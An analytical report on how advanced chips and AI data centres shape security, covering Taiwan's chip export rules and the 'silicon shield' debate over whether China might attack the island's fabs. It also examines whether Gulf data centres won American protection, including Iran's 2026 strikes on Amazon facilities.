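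Taiwan's rules are meant to slow the move of advanced chipmaking abroad. The government reviews chip companies' large investments in other countries, and a 2025 amendment strengthened its power to refuse those that would harm national security or the economy. Officials also apply a standard called N-2, which requires a fab abroad to use a process at least two generations older than the newest one in Taiwan. After TSMC announced an extra $100 billion investment in July 2026, the cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

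Whether TSMC's plans for Arizona meet the N-2 standard depends partly on what counts as a generation. TSMC began producing 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in the second half of 2027. Those processes are only one generation apart, and the standard requires two. The plan would meet it only if officials count A16, an improved version of the 2-nanometre process, as a separate generation and TSMC is already making A16 chips in Taiwan by then. Otherwise, 3-nanometre production in Arizona would have to wait for the A14 process, which TSMC expects to mass-produce in 2028.

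The standard also protects Taiwan's position in AI chips less than its position in phone chips. Phone chips are usually the first to use a new process, while AI chips tend to use slightly older ones. Factories in Arizona can already make some of today's AI chips and should be able to make the rest by the end of 2027, though AI chip designers will probably have begun moving to newer processes by then.

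Even so, according to the second Stimson article, the United States will need decades to match Taiwan's concentration of suppliers and skilled workers. Roy points to other threats to Taiwan's lead: a shrinking population, fewer students choosing science and engineering, and chronic water shortages. The island could lose some of its importance even if Washington stopped pressing for fabs.

### Would Americans support defending Taiwan?

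A president deciding whether to fight for Taiwan would have to consider public opinion, which has shifted a good deal in recent years. In 2021 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, found that 52% of Americans favoured using troops if China invaded Taiwan. This was the first majority since the council began asking in 1982. The Ronald Reagan Institute, a conservative foundation, found that support for committing American forces rose from 48% in 2024 to 60% in 2025.

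Public support depends heavily on the response proposed. When the Chicago Council asked Americans in 2022 about possible responses to a Chinese invasion, 76% supported sanctions and 65% supported sending more arms. Using the navy to stop a blockade had 62% support, but only 40% would have sent troops. The $14 billion package is therefore the kind of help most Americans supported.

These polls are weak evidence on whether chips affect American support for Taiwan. Support was higher in 2021, when a worldwide chip shortage was in the news, but Americans were also becoming more hostile to China. To separate the two effects, a survey would have to tell a random half of its respondents about Taiwan's chips and compare their answers with everyone else's, which none of these polls did.

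## Does the world's need for Taiwan's chips restrain China or tempt it?

A halt to Taiwan's chip exports would probably hurt China's economy more than America's, which gives Beijing some reason not to attack the island. But American export controls already keep many of the best AI chips made in Taiwan out of China, so a war that closed the island's chip factories might set China's AI companies back less than their American rivals. If that makes an attack more attractive to Beijing, any state that promises to defend Taiwan takes on a higher risk of war. So far, Beijing's behaviour seems to depend much more on its claim to the island and its chances of winning than on chips.

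### The silicon shield as an argument

The journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" for the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island, and argued for it in a 2001 book. Taipei Times (2009), reviewing his later documentary, summarised the argument as a claim that attacking Taiwan would be economic suicide for China. Andy Grove of Intel called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

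As an account of what restrains Beijing, the argument needs four premises:

1. China needs the chips that Taiwan makes.
2. A war would stop the supply.
3. The loss would be greater than China could accept.
4. China's leaders would give that loss more weight than their political aims.

Addison's early version of the silicon shield argument relied at least as much on the United States as on what China would lose by attacking. Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, wrote that American companies' dependence on the island made it highly probable that Washington would fight for it, as it had for Kuwait. That reasoning would hold even if China bought no chips. But American dependence has since grown enormously without producing a promise to fight, so the shield now has to depend more on China's losses.

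### How well the premises hold

China needs foreign chips. It imported about $385 billion of them in 2024, more than it spent on foreign crude oil, although many left the country again inside phones and computers. McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, cited an estimate that Chinese-owned companies made only 6% of the chips China used in 2020. Including foreign-owned fabs in China, the share was about 16%. Chinese production has grown since then, mostly in older chips.

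AI chips are the exception, because Washington has spent years cutting China off from them. It barred TSMC from supplying China's Huawei in 2020 and restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China in October 2022. In late 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Chinese customers provided 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 11% in 2024.

The controls have gaps. Huawei obtained TSMC silicon for some of its AI processors through another company, and in December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese buyers the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. Chinese phone makers can still order leading-edge chips from TSMC. Even so, an article in Lawfare argues that the controls could be weakening the restraint that Taiwan's chips place on China, because China has less reason to fear losing chips it already can't buy.

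The premise that war would stop the supply is stronger. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" (Taipei Times, 2022). The newspaper's earlier review had suggested that China could avoid attacking Hsinchu, where most of the factories then stood. That would probably not be enough to keep them running, since they also need power and a constant supply of foreign parts. The premise is weaker for a partial blockade, in which China might let through the cargoes it wanted, or for a takeover without fighting.

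China's loss would also be very large. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would cost China nearly three times the share of GDP that it would cost the United States, mostly because of missing chips. China's economy has not shrunk over a full year since 1976. Roger Cliff, a researcher at the US Army War College, thinks chips would add little to what China would lose in a war anyway. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast on McKinney and Harris's article, Cliff (2022) pointed out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth over $600 billion a year, which he put at nearly 5% of its economy. If Bloomberg's model is roughly right, he underestimates how much the loss of chips would add.

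The weakest premise is that Chinese leaders would put the economic loss first. Cliff argues that the benefits of unification to Beijing would be almost entirely symbolic, because it already has most of the trade and investment it could want from Taiwan. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how large a loss would deter it. He also thinks that leaders who seemed to be losing Taiwan for good could lose power, and would accept almost any harm to prevent that. The prospect of economic loss did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, although Europe was by far the largest buyer of its gas. President Putin either accepted the likely loss or misjudged it.

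McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders have other goals and have been willing to wait. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that Taiwan might return in a hundred years and that he would not want it back at once. This is good evidence of patience, but chips cannot explain it, because Taiwan did not license the American technology that started its chip industry until the following year.

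The long peace does not prove that the shield works either. Addison's film suggests that the shield kept the missile crisis of 1995–96 from escalating, but Taiwan's president at the time, Lee Teng-hui, said in the film that China had never intended to attack. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, said only that the shield raised the stakes. The film included no Chinese officials. In *Understanding the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, McKinney and Harris (2024) write that China's past restraint had several causes, each sufficient on its own, including that China lacked the forces for a quick conquest.

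### Why a country that is behind might want the fabs closed

The opposite argument is that the world's need for Taiwan's chips tempts China, because AI could give one country a lasting military advantage. A state that expects to lose the race for that advantage may prefer to stop it. Cutting off the supply of chips is an obvious way to do so, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which China already claims.

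In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argue that an invasion of Taiwan would damage Western AI much more than China's, because China spends as much on its own chip industry each year as the whole American CHIPS Act provided. They think an invasion could even turn the West's lead in AI chips into a decisive Chinese lead in AI. They use this to argue for building chip factories in the United States, but a Chinese planner could read the same passage as a reason to attack.

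China would be far from certain to come out ahead. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, notes that China also gets much of its compute from Taiwan, so the United States might keep a good part of its lead. China starts far behind in AI compute, and it could catch up within a few years of a cut-off only if its own fabs kept its stock of AI chips growing quickly without the Dutch machines that leading-edge processes require.

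A rough test shows how much depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Leaving aside any value they place on Taiwan itself, closing the fabs would make sense to them only if

q × D > C

Here q is the amount by which closing the fabs lowers the chance that the United States gains lasting dominance, D is the harm that dominance would do to China, and C is the cost of the war to China. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost China 11% of its roughly $20 trillion economy in the first year, so C is about $2.2 trillion. If closing the fabs lowered the chance of American dominance by 5 percentage points, D would have to exceed $44 trillion, more than two years of China's output, for the benefit to China to outweigh the cost. If it lowered the chance by 50 points, D would have to exceed only $4.4 trillion. The true threshold is higher because the estimate leaves out deaths, later years and the risk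 of nuclear war. But leaders who thought American dominance would end their rule might not put any limit on D.

### Sabotage, preventive war and the replies

Hendrycks and colleagues think states have easier ways to stop a rival. They propose that the great powers are already in what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with spying and hidden tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. If they are right, China could slow American AI without acting against Taiwan.

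Several researchers doubt that such threats would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and would be dangerously unstable.

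These objections are weaker when the target is Taiwan. Its leading-edge fabs are few and fragile, and they are in known locations outside American territory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the more extreme possible forms of sabotage between rivals. If China could neither hack American data centres nor safely bomb them, it might see the fabs as the least dangerous target left. Attacking them would still be safe only if the United States stayed out of the war, and China can't count on that.

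There are also more general reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They still think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) notes that AI would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power only if it undermined that power's ability to retaliate. China's nuclear arsenal is therefore a reason for it to fear a rival's AI less.

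Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the race will make war more likely. The newsletter *Import AI 430* summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that China might take extreme action against an American advantage even if that advantage was never technically possible. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of expert opinion on how likely such a conflict is, and Burdette's group at the low end.

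Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the danger by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Such a promise would be hard to believe from a country certain to gain overwhelming power, since an aggressive government would promise the same. It could still help if China was unsure whether such power was possible or whether Washington would abuse it. In the test above, this reassurance lowers D.

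### Does China's shortage of compute make an attack more likely?

China's shortage of AI chips gives it a stronger motive to shut down Taiwan's fabs but makes it less able to benefit from doing so. The further behind China is, the more it has to fear from American AI. But with few AI chips of its own and limited capacity to make more, China would need years to overtake the United States, whose installed chips would keep running.

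Rapid AI progress could make an attack on Taiwan either more or less tempting. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, which makes a sudden American lead easier to imagine. But closing Taiwan's fabs would take time to slow American AI development. An attack would come too late if the decisive advances were a year away, because American companies would already own most of the chips they needed. If the advances were ten years away, new fabs in America would have made Taiwan a less useful target. The temptation should therefore be greatest if Chinese leaders expect American dominance in perhaps two to five years.

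There is little sign that they think this way. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But American politicians may be giving it reason to worry. A US congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI in 2024, and Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

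### Threatening to break the nest

McKinney and Harris proposed strengthening the silicon shield by making Taiwan not worth taking. They thought China could probably take the island even if the United States intervened, and cited a Chinese analyst's claim that the Chinese military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and that American and Japanese forces would need 24 to respond.

Under the plan, Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, perhaps with an automatic mechanism so that Beijing could not hope Taiwan would change its mind. The United States would offer refuge to the engineers and lead a ban on chip exports to China. Taiwan could also aim missiles at fabs on the mainland. To make waiting easier for Beijing, Washington would repeat that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence.

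McKinney and Harris cite Sweden as a precedent, because it threatened to wreck its iron mines if Germany invaded in the Second World War. But Sweden was also selling Germany the ore, so Germany had something to lose by invading. McKinney and Harris wrote a year before the US export controls of October 2022, which have since cut off much of the AI chip supply that China would have lost by invading Taiwan.

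Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that foreign suppliers could stop the fabs without anyone destroying them. According to Taiwan News, he said that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg". After the American congressman Seth Moulton raised the option of blowing up TSMC in May 2023, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. Hioe (2023) observed in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom that an American attack on the fabs would be an act of war against Taiwan.

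Moulton had mentioned the option as an example of the debate, without endorsing it. FTV News reported that a clip omitting this context spread widely on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, under a title calling for bombing TSMC to hold China back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that such talk helps Chinese propagandists and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and recommends threatening a chip embargo instead.

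Cliff, following a critique by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, adds that destroying the fabs would add little to China's losses in a war. This seems right even if he underrates the chips, because an invasion would probably stop the fabs whether or not anyone blew them up. The threat to destroy them might deter a government that wanted Taiwan's chips, but it could encourage one that wanted America to lose them, since carrying it out would achieve that aim.

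### Telling the explanations apart

The Council on Foreign Relations considers chips a minor factor. China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry, and the think tank believes it would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. In the Council's view, Beijing will attack if it thinks it is losing Taiwan politically or is confident of a military victory.

The three explanations make different predictions about when China would put more military pressure on Taiwan:

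| Change | If chips restrain China | If chips tempt China | If sovereignty and military odds decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| China makes more of its own advanced chips | More pressure | More pressure | Little change |
| Washington tightens its chip controls | More pressure | More pressure | Little change |
| America makes more of its own chips | Little change | Less pressure | Little change, unless it weakens American support |
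| American AI suddenly pulls ahead | Little change | More pressure | Little change, unless it shifts the military balance |
| Taiwan moves towards formal independence | Little change | Little change | More pressure |

China's growing self-sufficiency in chips cannot show whether the world's need for Taiwan's chips restrains China or tempts it, because both theories predict the same result. Analysts often treat self-sufficiency as the key indicator, but the construction of American chip factories and sudden advances in American AI are more informative. Slow trends are poor evidence in any case, because China's armed forces, its chip industry and American AI have all advanced at the same time.

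The timing of China's actions favours the political explanation. China held large exercises in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. It held more in December 2025, days after Washington announced its record arms sale to Taiwan, and described the exercises as "severe punishment for separatist forces", according to the Polish Casimir Pulaski Foundation. It responded to chip controls with economic measures, such as banning gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened the controls.

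Exercises are public signals, though, and a government that planned to attack because of AI would have good reason to hide it. Evidence from inside China, such as war plans that either spare or target the fabs, would reveal more. A sudden effort to stockpile chips and spare parts would suggest that Beijing expected to be cut off from supplies, but it might also stockpile them for a war over sovereignty.

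## Can AI data centres buy the Gulf states protection?

The Gulf states make almost none of the parts of an AI chip. They offer American technology companies cheap energy and large amounts of money, and their leaders hope that Washington will defend a region where those companies keep valuable machines. So far there is little sign that data centres have this effect. Military bases, diplomacy and an Israeli air strike did more than computing to bring about American promises of protection to Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). When Iran attacked the Gulf in March 2026, it hit Amazon's data centres on the second day of the war.

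### The offer to American companies

Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" for the Gulf's rulers. Semafor quoted him shortly before the war and described the idea as untested.

American companies have reasons to build data centres abroad. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of CSIS cite a projection that the figure will triple by 2028. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area, and an Annenberg poll found that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months of 2026, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Equipment is also in short supply. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and the White House has since restricted foreign components for the grid.

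These problems could push data centres to Canada or India as easily as to the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues for the Gulf in particular. The region has some of the cheapest energy in the world and state funds willing to spend the $30–50 billion that a gigawatt of computing costs, although the largest American companies can build on that scale themselves. It is also close to South Asia, where a user gets a reply from a Gulf server in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast.

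| Project | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | Officials are revising the layout |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase of that campus | 1 gigawatt, about $30 billion | Under construction, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and about 6 by 2034 | Plans include a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI and up to 84 megawatts with Nvidia |
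| Qai, Qatar's state AI company, with the investor Brookfield | $20 billion | Going ahead, according to Brookfield |
| Microsoft in the UAE | $15.2 billion through 2029 | Announced in 2025 |
| Amazon in Saudi Arabia | $5.3 billion | Announced before the war |

Soliman puts the combined capacity of the data centres planned by the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. That is nearly as much power as Epoch AI estimates all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. But the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be less than 2% of that global total. The United States doesn't yet depend on computing in the Gulf, though it may come to.

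The known terms of the exchange also do not include protection. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, said in Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* that competition with China was probably the main motive of American AI policy. A government that mainly wants to keep Gulf money and energy from China can control who gets the chips without promising to defend the Gulf states.

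### What Washington has promised

Of the Gulf states, Qatar has the strongest written promise of American protection. In *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), an executive order, President Trump made it American policy to "guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of the country against external attack. The United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security, and would take "all lawful and appropriate measures" in response, including military ones if necessary. Trump also ordered joint planning with Qatar on how to respond to such an attack.

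The order leaves the choice of response to the president and gives nobody a right to enforce it. A data centre could count as critical infrastructure, though the order does not define the term. Trump justified the order by saying that Qatar had hosted American forces, supported security operations and acted as a mediator. He did not mention AI, investment or gas.

Accounts differ about what prompted the order. Semafor connects it to Iran's missile strike on Qatar in June 2025. AP (2025) and CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* connect it mainly to Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Doha on 9 September. The timing suggests Israel's strike prompted it. Trump signed the order 20 days after that strike, on 29 September, when the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was visiting the White House. Trump also arranged for Netanyahu to apologise to Qatar by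 telephone from the Oval Office. An American interest in computing is a poor explanation for a promise to deter Israel, a close American partner.

Saudi Arabia signed a Strategic Defense Agreement with the United States in November 2025, but neither government released the text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists easier access for American arms companies, Saudi payments towards American costs, F-35 fighters and nearly 300 tanks, but no duty to defend the kingdom. The Council on Foreign Relations says the agreement also expands American military access. Trump also named Saudi Arabia a major non-NATO ally, but that status carries no security commitment, according to Daily Sabah's *US designates Saudi major non-NATO ally as MBS visits Washington*.

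The Saudis had wanted a defence treaty for years, so the defence agreement may not have been payment for the memorandum on AI that the two governments signed during the same visit. Gause (2025), in *Trump-MBS summit*, writes that President Biden was negotiating such a treaty until Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, and calls the lack of a clear public promise from Trump a setback for Riyadh. Saudi Arabia had signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, which suggests that it was not relying on Washington alone.

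The UAE offers the best evidence that technology helped a Gulf state strengthen its defence ties with the US. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024), Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, partly on the grounds of "cooperation in advanced technology and acquisition". The same statement welcomed Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in May 2025 the two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent to develop the partnership, during the presidential visit that also produced the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus.

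Even so, the UAE's new status as a Major Defense Partner brought mainly joint training and exercises. Biden affirmed an American commitment to the UAE's "security and territorial defense", but in a non-binding joint statement. India is the only other Major Defense Partner, and the United States has never promised to defend it.

| Country | Commitment | Place on the ladder | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
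| Qatar | Order of September 2025 | Executive order | Israel's strike on Doha |
| Saudi Arabia | Agreement and ally status of November 2025 | Defence-partner status, plus an agreement with an unpublished text | Years of Saudi requests for a treaty |
| UAE | Major Defense Partner, 2024; letter of intent, 2025 | Defence-partner status | Long military cooperation, with technology as a secondary reason |

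American troops use bases in all three countries, which probably does more to make the promises believable than any of these documents.

### The strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that hosted American forces and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade passes.

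Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and started fires, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War*. A drone also struck near a third site, in Bahrain, damaging equipment and disrupting its power. Atalan reports in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that a strike in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again, and that shrapnel from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai.

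Banking and payment apps failed, and some people could not pay for taxis or order food. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, but some Gulf governments could not do so because their laws required them to keep sensitive public data inside the country. Reuters found that AWS services in the region were still disrupted in September. Soliman says this was the first time that military action had disrupted a major American technology company's services.

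Iran's Revolutionary Guards also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. G42 was one of only two companies on the list from outside the United States. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Reuters confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war.

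Iran justified the strikes by pointing to the American military's use of AI. The United States has acknowledged using Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven to make decisions in the war, according to Alhurra. Responsible Statecraft argues that the same cloud was serving Gulf banks and processing targeting data, but the evidence for this is thin. Claude runs on AWS, which has data centres around the world. Amazon also keeps classified American government work in separate facilities, so military work may never have passed through the damaged buildings. Iran could still have believed that it did, or used the claim as an excuse.

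### What the United States did about it

By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones in the war. Soliman reports that 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something, so defences stopped roughly 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. The Gulf states owned much of this air defence and had bought a large part of it from the United States.

These defences covered whole countries. None of the accounts by Reuters, Soliman, Atalan and Responsible Statecraft describes an American operation to guard the data centres or a reprisal for the attacks on them. A separate reprisal would have been hard to recognise, since American aircraft were already bombing Iran. But in May Soliman was still recommending that defence arrangements give computing sites the same priority as energy facilities, which suggests that the sites did not have that priority.

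The war is a poor test of whether the United States would defend a Gulf state, because the United States started it. Iran's attack on Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex hit the kind of infrastructure Trump had promised to defend, but the United States was already fighting Iran. The Gulf states had privately lobbied against the war, and the Americans did not meaningfully consult them before it began. The clients, rather than their guarantor, were drawn into an ally's war.

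The war is a better test of the simpler hope that Iran would hesitate to hit property belonging to the largest American companies, and Iran did not hesitate.

American forces have given ships more visible protection. Pakistan brokered a truce on 8 April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The Strait of Hormuz then reopened, according to India TV News' *Iran signals greater control over Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The peace did not hold, and CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported that by late August Iran was promoting a proposal to reopen the strait again.

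Talks had stalled by 23 November, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iranian ports, Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen were repeatedly attacking Saudi military and oil sites. In early December, Iran claimed that more tankers had hit mines despite American military protection, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

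The United States has long worked to keep tankers moving in the Gulf, and its reasons have not changed since the 1980s. If compute had become a comparable reason to use force, there should be an order, deployment or official statement identifying the data centres as something American forces must defend. The strikes on Amazon gave Washington an obvious occasion for one.

### Gas, helium and the fabs

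The Gulf also matters to AI because its gas helps power Taiwan's chip factories. Qatar, one of the largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, supplied roughly 30% of Taiwan's before the war. Gas provides more than two-fifths of Taiwan's electricity, and the island stores only about eleven days' supply. When Hormuz closes, Taiwan has to quickly find other gas for the power stations that serve TSMC's fabs.

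Qatar also produced about a third of the world's helium. Fabs use the gas to cool silicon wafers because it carries heat well and reacts with almost nothing. South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI chips, bought well over half of its helium from Qatar. Like gallium, helium is a by-product. Plants separate it from natural gas, so helium production falls when gas production stops. Buyers can't easily keep large reserves, because liquid helium slowly boils away and a shipping container holds it for only weeks.

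Supplies of liquefied gas and helium both failed in March. The attacks on Ras Laffan halted production of liquefied gas and pushed European gas prices to a four-year high, Joseph Farsakh reports in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. But chip factories evidently kept working, since TrendForce put contract chipmakers' revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at about $53 billion, even though the Strait of Hormuz was closed for most of that quarter. Asian buyers could bid for gas from the United States and Australia, and chipmakers need so little helium for each chip that they can outbid most other users for it.

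This link gives Washington a reason to keep Hormuz open and defend Ras Laffan. It strengthens Qatar's claim to protection more than the UAE's or Saudi Arabia's. But the claim is limited because the United States is also a leading producer of gas and helium. With enough time and spare capacity, it could ship more of both to Taiwan and South Korea instead of defending Qatar.

### Did the bet make the Gulf safer?

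Yacoubian and Zabin, writing just before the war, expected compute to tie the United States to the Gulf much more closely than official American strategy acknowledged. They thought the United States would rely on the Gulf to expand AI quickly, while the Gulf would rely on American technology to diversify its economy.

The first half of this is mostly a forecast, but the second half is already true. Data centres are also among the easiest parts of the AI supply chain to build somewhere else. The cost-benefit test for protection gives a rough idea of how much spending they could justify. At $30–50 billion a gigawatt, the full 10 gigawatts would cost $300–500 billion. If American forces lowered the yearly chance of losing all of it by 2 percentage points, the invented figure in the earlier example, they would save $6–10 billion a year on average. That would cover the peacetime cost of the American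 presence in the Gulf only if the lower estimates of that cost are right. Stargate UAE alone would justify about $600 million a year.

The real American loss might be smaller, because Gulf funds pay for much of the construction, or larger, if companies ran services there that they couldn't quickly move.

Farsakh thinks that siding with the United States may have caused the danger it was meant to prevent. He points out that the UAE, which recognised Israel and worked closely with its security services, suffered fiercer attacks than Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, which had kept more distance. This is some evidence for his view, but keeping more distance did not protect Qatar's gas plants. Farsakh himself cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long war could shrink the economies of Qatar and Kuwait by as much as 14% each, compared with about 5% for the UAE and 3% for Saudi Arabia. All four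 countries hosted American forces, which may have mattered more to Iran than their choice of cloud provider.

He expects the Gulf states to seek more independence from Washington without giving up American technology. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said nearly the opposite in May: "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it." An ambassador would say that publicly whatever his government privately thought, but the UAE's conduct since then has been consistent with his statement.

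Soliman argues that the strikes did not scare away investors because the Gulf's money, energy and location had not changed. He has been mostly right. Brookfield confirmed its $20 billion project in Qatar, and in October an Nvidia executive said that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

The strikes did lead Pure DC, a British data-centre developer, to pause investment decisions on its expansion in Abu Dhabi. Atalan reports that within a couple of weeks, Indian operators received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts of capacity from customers looking for somewhere safer. Soliman compares the Gulf with Taiwan and South Korea, which built up their industries under threat. But Taiwanese and Korean companies were defending their own countries, while Amazon and Microsoft can build their next data centres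 elsewhere.

### Spreading out and digging in

The UAE is meanwhile taking steps to protect itself. It had planned its 5-gigawatt campus as a single ten-square-mile site, but six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that officials were revising the plan. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead. The first phase will continue near Al Dhafra with some added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground halls, and sites inside the northern mountains for the most sensitive data. The designs also include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. G42 said work was going as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

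Soliman took the wartime interception rates as a sign that defending data centres was "eminently feasible", but the rates are less reassuring for a single building. If defences have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, an attack by 20 drones still has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Large missile defence systems also fire interceptors that cost far more than the drones. Given these numbers, it makes sense to spread the campus out, because an attacker would need many hits to disable it, although the UAE would have more places to guard.

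The new plan to put servers inside a mountain may be a sign that Abu Dhabi isn't fully confident of American protection. A confident government would have less reason to do this, though it would still have some, since even a willing protector can't stop every drone.

### Chips as a reward for military help

The war did bring the UAE export concessions from Washington. In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the UAE's government and approved companies from licences for advanced AI chips, in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It also eased exports of military equipment. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE joined a group of NATO members and other close allies, and is the only country in it outside the international export-control agreements. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

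The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the easing to the country's status as a defence partner and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the attack on Iran. Gulf rulers had hoped that hosting chips would earn them military protection, but the UAE got chips in return for military help.

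Officials had other motives too. The rule cites the UAE's trade with the United States and its investments there, which it values at over $1 trillion. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticised the decision, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Under the rule, two Emirati AI companies are also expected to become American, and must reapply to keep their exemption if they have not done so by 6 April 2027. The change would give Washington a slightly larger stake in the UAE's safety, but also more control over the companies' chips.

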